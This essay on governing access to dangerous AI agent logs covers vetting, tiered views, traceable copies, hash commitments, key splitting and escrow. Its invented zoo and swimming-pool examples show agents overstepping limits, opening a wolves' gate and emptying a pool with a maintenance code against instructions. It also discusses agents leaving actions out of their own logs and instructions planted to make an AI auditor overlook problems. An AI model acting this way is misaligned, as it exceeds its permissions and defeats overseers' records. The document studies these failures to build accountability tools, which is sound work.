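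The team decided what belonged in a tier by comparing each item with what a misuser could already do using open-source tools. Alexanian says this comparison let them publish more, and the final paper includes a good deal that the draft left out. Researchers had told her that they found the work more convincing than earlier warnings because it came with data.

### How IBBIS judges applicants

In the process Horvitz (2025) describes in *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian says the checks are based partly on those DNA companies run on their customers, and are meant to find reasons to keep someone out. Applicants should usually pass if they have a plausible purpose and either a recognisable institution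 or a good explanation for not having one. Rejected applicants get a list of the reasons and an invitation to reply if they disagree.

The researchers gave IBBIS an endowment, a fund whose investment returns are meant to cover storage, distribution and the running of the scheme permanently. Horvitz does not give the amount, but if the scheme cost $100,000 a year and IBBIS could safely spend 4% of the fund annually, the fund would need to be $2.5 million. The agreement also provides for declassifying material when the risk subsides, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

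Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published figures on applications or approvals, so outsiders cannot tell whether access is as easy as Alexanian intends.

The scheme has an organisation willing to choose the readers and money to pay for it, both of which the bird flu papers lacked in 2012. It also had an easier task, because the DNA companies that most needed the details already had them and the restricted material is a fixed set of files from one study. A company with 481 million transcripts could not send each one to a committee for review.

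IBBIS also has closer ties to the study than a gatekeeper ideally would. Alexanian is one of the researchers who decided what to restrict, and the endowment came from the researchers' side. These ties matter little when the researchers are keen for others to test their work. If the restricted material were a log that embarrassed the company paying for the scheme, applicants could reasonably ask for a committee with no such ties.

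### Classifying data by danger

Two recent proposals would set rules for access to biological data and AI tools before a dispute arises. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, compares them. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in *Science*, propose Biosecurity Data Levels, which would put stricter controls on more dangerous biological data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, would instead control access to AI tools according to how risky each tool is.

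Controlling access to tools is not enough, because someone who is refused a tool can try to train one on open data. Developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Restricting data can therefore limit what a model can do, though it also makes the missing data more valuable to anyone who wants to train a model on it. Other AI systems can also gain a capability from interaction logs, so a reviewer who considers only what a human could do with a log will set its restriction level too low.

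The same blogger objects in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that the proposed levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, including studies of which mutations helped it enter human cells or escape antibodies. People working on vaccines and treatments needed those studies quickly, so any classification scheme should name someone who can lower a level within hours in an emergency.

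Collections of chatbot conversations already use a rough form of classification. WildChat, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of ChatGPT. Anyone can download the conversations that automatic filters judged harmless, but researchers who want the rest have to apply and explain why. The filters mainly look for things like hate, harassment and sexual content, so they could miss a politely worded conversation about growing a pathogen and restrict a rude joke. Another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, keeps unsafe conversations in its main file and requires users to accept a licence, which discourages careless redistribution but would hardly stop someone determined to misuse the data.

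### Access to chatbot logs in the EU

These collections contain conversations that people chose to share. The companies' own archives are far larger, and researchers have generally had no right to see them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may change this, because it lets researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The resulting duties begin in January 2027, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that it is unclear how much of ChatGPT they cover. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many chats involve no search. Researchers might argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must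 also assess. The law covers risks to public security, so if that argument succeeds, researchers could ask, for example, how often users who persist after a refusal eventually get dangerous help.

The procedure itself would suit dangerous logs fairly well. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a national regulator decides who gets access. Applicants must prove that they belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, justify the data they want and show that they can protect it. The regulator then chooses whether to provide access through a copy of the data or a secure computer system run by the company or a third party. The company may ask for changes and propose mediation, but its commercial interests are not automatic grounds for refusal, and the regulator can address them by tightening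 the security conditions instead. The regulator also publishes an overview of each request it sends to a company.

In practice the procedure has been slow. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the day the system opened, 28 October 2025, for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator, which handles most large platforms because they have their EU bases there, refused about 80 working days later. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) report in *If at first you don't succeed* that the application failed five of seven conditions. The team failed to prove even its university affiliations, because the documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

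By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests but none had obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with the platforms that month to help launch the first requests. Accounts from September conflict. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research group, was already using its vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. Twelve days later, Bruns (2026) wrote in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, a report of a conference talk, that regulators had approved no requests for non-public data. In either case, few researchers, if any, had gained access after almost eleven months.

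### One record, several views

If a holder prepares a separate document for each group of readers, people may be able to compare the differently redacted copies, as they could with the Epstein files. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a design that would help. The design is for *route receipts*, short records of how an AI service handled a request, including which version of the model answered and whether a backup system was used. The service keeps one record, and each field has rules about who may see how much of it.

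Users see brief labels such as "search used" or "safety restriction applied". Developers also see the exact model version or its general class, the kinds of tools it used and whether the answer was complete. Administrators see patterns across many requests, including signs that someone is probing the system for weaknesses. Auditors see the most, including the reason for each redaction and evidence of who had access. Every receipt must list its redactions, so a reader can always tell that something is missing.

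Schmalbach proposes this but has not tested it on a live service. The receipts also leave out the model's reasoning. In the zoo example, a receipt might show which model version opened the wolves' gate and which tool it used, but not how it justified opening the gate. An interaction log could use the same field-by-field rules and still include the reasoning for readers who need it.

Applied to the zoo's log, the design might have four tiers:

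| Reader | What they see, and how | A question they can answer | A question they cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A published copy with the instruction, the times and each action; labels replace the commands and the reasoning | Did the agent obey the zoo? | Why did it open the wolves' gate? |
| Researchers who study AI conduct | The same copy with the reasoning restored, except for the method, and logs of 200 similar runs, on a secure system | How did the agent justify it, and how often do agents do this? | Do the commands work on other gates? |
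| Lock engineers | The commands and the gate's responses, on a supervised computer | Could the test have jammed the gate open, and does the manufacturer's update prevent a repeat? | Did the agent know it was breaking a rule? |
| Incident investigators | The complete original and the model itself, at the developer's offices | Would a clearer instruction have stopped it, and did the other copies leave out anything important? | Who at the zoo gave the agent access to every gate? |

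The researchers are probably the largest vetted group, and they never receive the commands, though someone with an engineer's knowledge still has to redact their copy. The engineers receive the commands but none of the private or commercial material. Only a few investigators see everything, and even they need the zoo's records to find out who authorised the access.

### Leaks and traceable copies

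Vetting reduces the number of dishonest readers, but an honest reader's laptop can still be stolen. Adding readers also raises the chance that one of them will misjudge the danger and release the log, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Keeping the log on the holder's system means that there is no copy on a reader's laptop to steal, but a reader can still memorise a six-digit code.

Traceable copies help identify the source of a leak. The holder varies small details between copies, such as the spacing after a line or the wording of an editor's note. If each place has two variants, n places give 2^n distinguishable copies, so five places are enough for 30 readers. A leaked excerpt that contains only three of the five would still narrow the suspects to about four. The holder needs many more places in practice, because leakers can retype the text, and two who compare their copies can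 find and remove the differences. The holder should not vary the transcript's own words, because that would damage it as evidence.

Traceable copies deter leaks by readers who have something to lose. But a thief who steals a researcher's copy can leak it and let the researcher take the blame, so when a leak is traced to a researcher, the holder of the records should investigate before concluding that the researcher leaked it.

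### Exclusion and delay

Strict conditions favour large institutions. According to Bruns, applicants for non-public data under the DSA must meet international information-security standards and apply separately for each platform. A well-staffed university can do this, but a freelance journalist or someone harmed by a chatbot cannot apply at all. Security rules can also exclude researchers who already work with a dataset. In *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research*, Michelman (2026) describes a neuroscientist in Kentucky who went to download data from a long-running study of children's brains and found that it now fell under a demanding federal security standard. The new rules have also prompted workarounds.

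The best remedy is for the gatekeeper to provide the secure system, so that an applicant needs a good reason and a clean record but not expensive computers. IBBIS's willingness to consider applicants without an institutional affiliation is also worth copying.

Access can come too late to be useful. Eighty working days is about 16 weeks, by which time a company may have deleted the log. An application should therefore immediately oblige the company to preserve the records, whatever the eventual decision. Gatekeepers could also vet a pool of engineers, biologists and other specialists in advance, so that after an incident they would only need to check the purpose of the request.

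Missing a deadline for reviewing an application should have consequences. The overdue application could pass to a second reviewer, and the delay could be made public, but granting access automatically would be reckless when the records describe a weapon method. Applicants also have a responsibility to prepare their requests well, since, as Goanta and Iamnitchi point out, bad requests add to a queue that one small authority has to clear.

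### When a company chooses its critics

A company that controls access can favour friendly readers by replying more slowly to hostile ones, even if it refuses no one. According to Bruns, platforms objected to the DSA's access rules by arguing that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, although the platforms regularly sell such data.

An independent gatekeeper should manage access, and it has to control the rules for granting requests as well as the list of approved readers. Vivli, a platform for sharing clinical trial data, receives requests for drug companies' studies. One research team wanted three Pfizer studies to help predict how children with depression would respond to antidepressants. Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* records that the request was refused because it fell outside Pfizer's own sharing policy. A company that writes the policy can rule out a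 whole line of research before anyone applies. Still, publishing each refusal with its reason is an easy and useful safeguard, because anyone can see which companies refuse most and on what grounds. IBBIS could do the same without revealing anything about the sequences it holds.

For AI logs, the independent committee that controls access should also be able to overrule the company's classification. Otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing but harmless passage from the public by putting it in the highest tier. An appeal to specialists who have read the passage would usually settle the matter. If they remain divided, as the bird flu board did, the company should at least have to describe publicly what the passage shows about the agent's conduct.

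### Findings without evidence

A vetted reader may discover something important and be unable to prove it in public. Suppose the developer of the zoo's agent announces that the wolves' gate opened by accident, but a vetted engineer reads the log and sees that the agent's commands addressed that gate specifically. The engineer can publish this conclusion but not the commands that support it. If the developer denies it, the public cannot check the log to see who is right.

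Goanta and Iamnitchi expect the same difficulty under the DSA. Contracts will prevent researchers from sharing data outside their team, so other scientists cannot check the results. Researchers may also be unable to write the peer-reviewed articles that universities reward. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review and publication.

Tiered access is a partial solution because a second team can apply for the same material and repeat the work. IBBIS's scheme is designed to allow this. The first team can publish its questions, its criteria and any harmless code, and a journal's reviewers can read the restricted evidence under the same terms as the team. In the zoo's case, the gatekeeper could appoint another engineer to check the disputed lines and publish a short statement of whether they support the claim. The access agreement should let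 readers publish conclusions without the company's consent, once the company has had a fixed period to point out dangerous details.

Some conclusions are dangerous to publish even when the records stay restricted. If the engineer finds that the manufacturer's update does not block the commands, announcing this would tell thieves that they can still open hundreds of gates. Coordinated disclosure suits this case, provided the access agreement protects the engineer's right to publish once the manufacturer's deadline for a fix has passed.

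## Sealing a log and releasing it only under set conditions

Vetting readers is useful only if an intact log still exists. A developer with the only copy can delete it, change it or refuse to hand it over. Some logs are also too dangerous to show even to vetted readers until someone has fixed the weakness they describe. Escrow is meant to address both problems. The developer gives up the power to alter the log or block its release, and nobody else can read it until agreed conditions hold.

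### The steps

Suppose the operator of a public swimming pool asks an AI agent to find out why the wave machine starts by itself at night, and tells it to touch nothing else. The agent discovers an eight-digit maintenance code that controls every pump of the make the pool uses, and uses the code to empty the paddling pool "to rule out a leak". Waterworks use the same pumps, and the manufacturer needs two years to replace the controllers. The public should eventually see what the agent did, and investigators may need the log sooner if pumps elsewhere start to malfunction.

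The agent's developer could seal the log like this:

1. It saves the complete log, with nothing removed.
2. It computes a short code from the file, called a *hash*, and publishes it. This is the commitment.
3. It encrypts the log and gives a copy of the encrypted file to an outside organisation, because otherwise it could simply delete the file.
4. It divides the decryption key among five custodians, so that any three can rebuild it.
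5. It agrees the release conditions with them. For example, the public gets the log once the manufacturer has replaced the controllers, and a named investigator gets it earlier if a waterworks reports an attack.
6. When a condition holds, three custodians combine their parts of the key and open the file.
7. The recipient hashes the opened log and compares the result with the published code.

Conditions should be facts that the custodians can check. "When it is safe" would let whoever judges safety withhold the log for ever.

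The custodians cannot see inside the encrypted file, so a dishonest developer could encrypt the wrong file without their noticing. They would find out only when they opened it, perhaps years later, and the hashes did not match. An outside witness should therefore watch the first four steps. If the developer keeps a readable copy afterwards, escrow still prevents it from suppressing the log, but thieves could steal that copy.

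### Hashes and append-only records

The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be *binding*, so that the owner cannot later open it to reveal a different file, and *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the contents.

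A plain hash does not hide anything that people can guess. If the developer published the hash of the eight-digit pump code alone, anyone could hash all 100 million possible codes and look for the match. A proper commitment hashes the data together with a long random number, which the owner keeps secret until the commitment is opened.

Each new entry in a growing log can include the hash of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The owner could still recompute the whole chain, or drop the latest entries, which *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) calls a *truncation attack*. Outsiders can detect either change if they hold a recent hash from the chain. In 1995 the company Surety began printing such hashes in the classified advertisements of The New York Times, where nobody could alter them later.

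An *append-only* log is one that people can add to but cannot alter without detection. Certificate Transparency is a system of public append-only logs that record the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates. It arranges the hashes of the entries in a tree, so anyone can check one entry without downloading the rest. In a similar log of 80 million events, the proof needed for this check is only 3 kilobytes.

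Who keeps the log also matters. Amazon's CloudTrail lets customers check that nobody has changed the logs of their cloud activity, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this check assumes Amazon is honest, so it is no help in a dispute with Amazon.

### What a commitment proves

A matching hash shows that the pool log has not changed since the developer sealed it, but the log may already have been false or incomplete at that point. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that a commitment does not by itself prove who wrote a record, whether anyone authorised the actions in it, or whether it is true.

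In an invented example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. Checking the log again cannot show which happened, because an email that never entered the log leaves no broken link between entries.

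Zhao proves a general version of this. Two histories can differ only in one forbidden action, which the agent took in the second and left out of its log. The log is the same in both, so a method that reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both and cannot safely conclude that the agent did nothing forbidden. Hashes and signatures don't help, because they are also the same in both histories.

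The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor its operator writes, such as the mail gateway's log or the pump's own memory. METR could estimate how complete OpenAI's transcripts were because it had the agents' message board to compare them with. Such records are often missing. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents, and in all of them the software running the agent was the only writer of the record. When researchers altered records from a set of test runs, the best reader noticed only half of the changes. Zhao also reports a test with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none and a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

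Other designs partly close the gap. *No Decision Without a Record* describes a gate that approves an agent's action only after storing the record, but it covers only actions that pass through it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ties each claim in an agent's answer to the logged steps that produced it. Its checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in material from another claim, run or source, but they depend on the software recording the steps accurately.

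### Anthropic's sealed vulnerability reports

Since April 2026, Anthropic has published cryptographic commitments for software flaws that its models find. That month, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, made strong claims about the model but could not show most of the evidence, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. They instead published hashes of 15 documents and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of telling the maker of the affected software about the flaw.

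A July copy of the post, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, still showed all 15 hashes. That did not necessarily break the promise, since for a maker told on the day of the post, the 135 days ran until 20 August. A footnote concedes that the hashes prove nothing about the files' contents, which "could be empty". (Outsiders can in fact rule out a completely empty file, because its hash is well known, but they cannot rule out a worthless one.)

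The company now runs a much larger ledger, which listed 7,349 hashes on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Once the company has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds the flaw's severity. When the disclosure window closes, it names the software and publishes the underlying document, which anyone can hash and compare with the original entry. That document includes a hash of the attack code rather than the code itself, so Anthropic can reveal the flaw and keep the working attack sealed. Owners of dangerous logs could copy this arrangement.

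In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity counted 27 revealed findings nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch. Another ten were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day window had passed, though the company's policy allows exceptions. The ledger was also missing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had already publicised. By November the ledger included it, and Anthropic had revealed dozens of other findings. VulnCheck later found that maintainers had patched 18 of the revealed flaws before Anthropic reported them.

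This is a working case of commitment before disclosure, but it is not escrow, because Anthropic holds the documents and decides when to open them, and no custodian can release them if it refuses. Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, in which case outsiders see only a hash, a date and a label. The dates are weak evidence too, because they come from Anthropic's own records and, Anthropic says, can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can prove only that a hash is at least as old as the oldest saved copy of the ledger that contains it. *Mandato* (2026) proposes having an outside service timestamp batches of agent records, which would solve the dating problem.

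It is also impossible to tell what is missing from the ledger. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, many of which may not be real, and the ledger covers only those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The sealed documents are finished reports rather than logs of how the model worked, but the method would suit logs too. Publishing hashes of the six transcripts that Anthropic withheld from its test incidents would take almost no effort, and would let a future reader check that nobody had changed the transcripts since then.

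### Dividing the key among five custodians

The usual way to divide a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random parabola that equals 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each custodian one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Any three custodians can work out the parabola and recover the 7, but two can't, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points. Real schemes use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the key.

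If each custodian is independently available with probability *p*, the chance that at least three of the five are available is

**P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵**

Suppose any three of five custodians can together open a sealed log. If each has an independent 90% chance of being available, the chance that at least three are available is 99.1%. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised, which would allow theft, is 0.12%. Requiring more custodians to open the log lowers the risk of theft but also lowers the chance that the log can be opened when needed.

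| Custodians needed | Release succeeds | Thieves can rebuild the key |
|---|---|---|
| A single custodian | 90% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| All 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring every key holder to take part in unsealing a log is risky, even when the holders are experts. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because one of three key holders had lost their share and the system needed all three shares.

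The risk also grows with time. If the 5% is an annual figure and custodians keep the same shares for ten years, each custodian has a 40% chance of being compromised, and the chance that thieves collect three shares is 32%. If the custodians replace all the shares every year and destroy the old ones, thieves can't combine shares stolen in different years, and the ten-year risk falls to about 1.2%. *EigenAI* (2026), a design for checking AI systems' work, includes regular share replacement.

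### When custodians fail together

These figures assume that custodians fail independently, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose all five store their shares with the same software, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a way into it. The chance of theft then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more custodians who use that software would not bring it below 1%.

Having several custodians in one country causes a similar problem. If three are in the same country and there is a 5% chance that its government forbids them to take part, the chance of a successful release drops from 99.1% to 94.2%. A hostile government could also force the same three to open the log. The developer could put pressure on custodians without a court order, for example if three of them are charities that depend on its donations.

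A sensible rule is that no country, supplier or funder should have influence over more than two of the five, though even two is risky. If thieves get two shares through a common weakness, they need only one of the remaining three and have a 14% chance of getting it. If the two are instead unavailable, release requires all three of the others, which succeeds 73% of the time.

*TRUST* (2026) proposes encrypting each part of an AI system's reasoning with its own key and giving each auditor only the keys for their part, so that a thief who corrupted one auditor would get only a fragment. In a dangerous log, however, that fragment might contain the pump code.

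### Removing lines without breaking the seal

If the developer makes a single hash of the whole log and later publishes only part of it, readers could not tell an honest redaction from a forgery, because removing even one line changes the hash.

A *redactable signature* lets a developer withhold part of a log while readers can still verify the rest. The developer adds a random number to each line, hashes each line separately, and signs a hash of all the hashes. To withhold a line containing a pump code, the developer publishes that line's hash in place of its text. Readers hash the visible lines, combine those hashes with the published one, and check the result against the signature. They can see where a line was removed, but the random number prevents them from checking guesses at the code against the hash. Mobile driving licences in some American states use the same idea to let a shop confirm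 a customer's age without seeing their address.

The signature stays valid when parts of the log are removed, but not when they are rewritten, so the developer has to present a generalised description such as "agent enters a maintenance code" as a separate note. The developer should also sign the log in small pieces, because if the code and the agent's excuse for using it are on one line, removing the code also removes the excuse. Some versions of these signatures hide the fact that anything was removed, which makes them unsuitable for audits.

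Sealing the log before redacting it is just as important. If the developer deletes the agent's excuse and then seals what is left, the seal will still verify, and nobody checking it will know that the excuse existed. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) makes this criticism of systems that redact records as they write them. It proposes hashing the full details of each agent action first and deciding afterwards which of them to disclose. The owner can then disclose more or less in future without invalidating old entries.

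Oswal's system runs in a few private pilots. It relies on the customer's software to compute the hash, and that software could hash something other than what the agent did. He argues that such a customer would be forging evidence about its own conduct. That is reassuring when the customer wants an accurate record, but a company under investigation may not want one.

### Getting an answer without a copy

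An auditor does not need to see the pump code to find out whether the agent disobeyed the pool. In *protected computation*, a program reads the log and the auditor receives only the program's answer. One approach uses a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. The environment also produces a signed statement identifying the program it is running, so both sides can check that it is the one they agreed on.

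*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype with an AI auditor inside such an environment. The auditor reads private files and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested it on the public code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The auditor can use a small model that runs entirely inside the environment or a more capable one elsewhere, but using the latter sends some of the private material to that model's provider.

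The owner of the files could plant instructions in them for the AI auditor to overlook problems. Rowstron does not think the system can prevent this without making the audit worse, and relies on a tamper-evident record of what the auditor read. With an agent's log, the agent itself might have written such instructions.

Answers leak information too. The most that a session can reveal is

**number of questions × log₂(number of possible answers) bits**

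Rowstron allows about 40 questions with four possible answers each, or 80 bits in total. He notes that this is too little to extract a 256-bit encryption key. But four such sessions could reveal 320 bits, so the limit has to cover everyone who questions the log, over its whole lifetime. Even one session is enough to find the pump code, which takes 27 yes-or-no answers, and someone who already suspects how an attack works could confirm it with a single question. The questions themselves therefore have to be checked, even when their number is limited.

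The hardware is not perfectly secure either. In 2025 researchers extracted secret keys from several makers' trusted environments with equipment costing under $1,000, but they needed physical access to the machine. A company under audit has that access if it hosts the machine, so a third party should host it.

OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) argues that with such methods, the decision is whether to answer a particular question rather than whether to trust a researcher. OpenMined develops privacy software and had by then worked with LinkedIn, Dailymotion and X to let outside researchers study their recommendation systems. It said, however, that the technology was not yet widely deployed. The approach suits statistical questions about many users, but an answer about a single log is harder to separate from the log's contents.

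Newer designs address particular weaknesses. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes a service that checks agents' actions while they are still encrypted, without holding a key. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes protected hardware that must log each disclosure of a user's data before making it.

The parts of an escrow system are at very different stages.

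| Technique | In regular use | For AI records |
|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | Certificate Transparency | Anthropic's ledger of reports; Oswal's private pilots |
| Divided keys | A backup key for the internet's domain name system, which needs five of seven holders | Designs such as *TRUST* and *EigenAI* |
| Removable lines | Mobile driving licences | Possible with existing methods |
| Protected computation | Confidential cloud computing | Rowstron's prototype |

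### Objections from the debate over encryption keys

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key. Cryptographers and civil liberties groups objected, and the government dropped the plan within a few years. Several of the objections also apply to sealed logs.

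Custodians who hold key shares for hundreds of dangerous logs would be a tempting target for thieves, as wiretapping systems have been. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the official wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Wiretapping systems have to be online because police want to hear calls as they happen, but an investigator can usually wait a few days for a log, so custodians can keep their shares on paper in a safe. Developers can also use different custodians for different logs, and seal only the few that justify the trouble.

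People also find new uses for a key once it exists. News publishers have already obtained a court order for millions of ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, and police or divorce lawyers might want a sealed log for reasons unrelated to AI safety. An escrow agreement can list the permitted uses and set a date for destroying the log, but it cannot bind a court or a future legislature. It is safer to keep details that nobody needs out of the log. For example, the names of children in the paddling pool's booking system could go in a separate file with its own key and an early destruction date.

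The parties may also disagree over whether to open the log at all. The pump manufacturer might say it has replaced every controller while a waterworks says it has not, or a court in one country might order a release that a court in another forbids. The agreement should name who settles such disputes and give the developer a short period to object. Custodians should also publish a notice of every request to open the log, unless the law forbids it. Spreading custodians across countries makes it harder for one government to force a release, but it can also obstruct a legitimate court order. A court with authority over the developer can avoid that problem by ordering it to produce the log directly, if the developer still has a readable copy.
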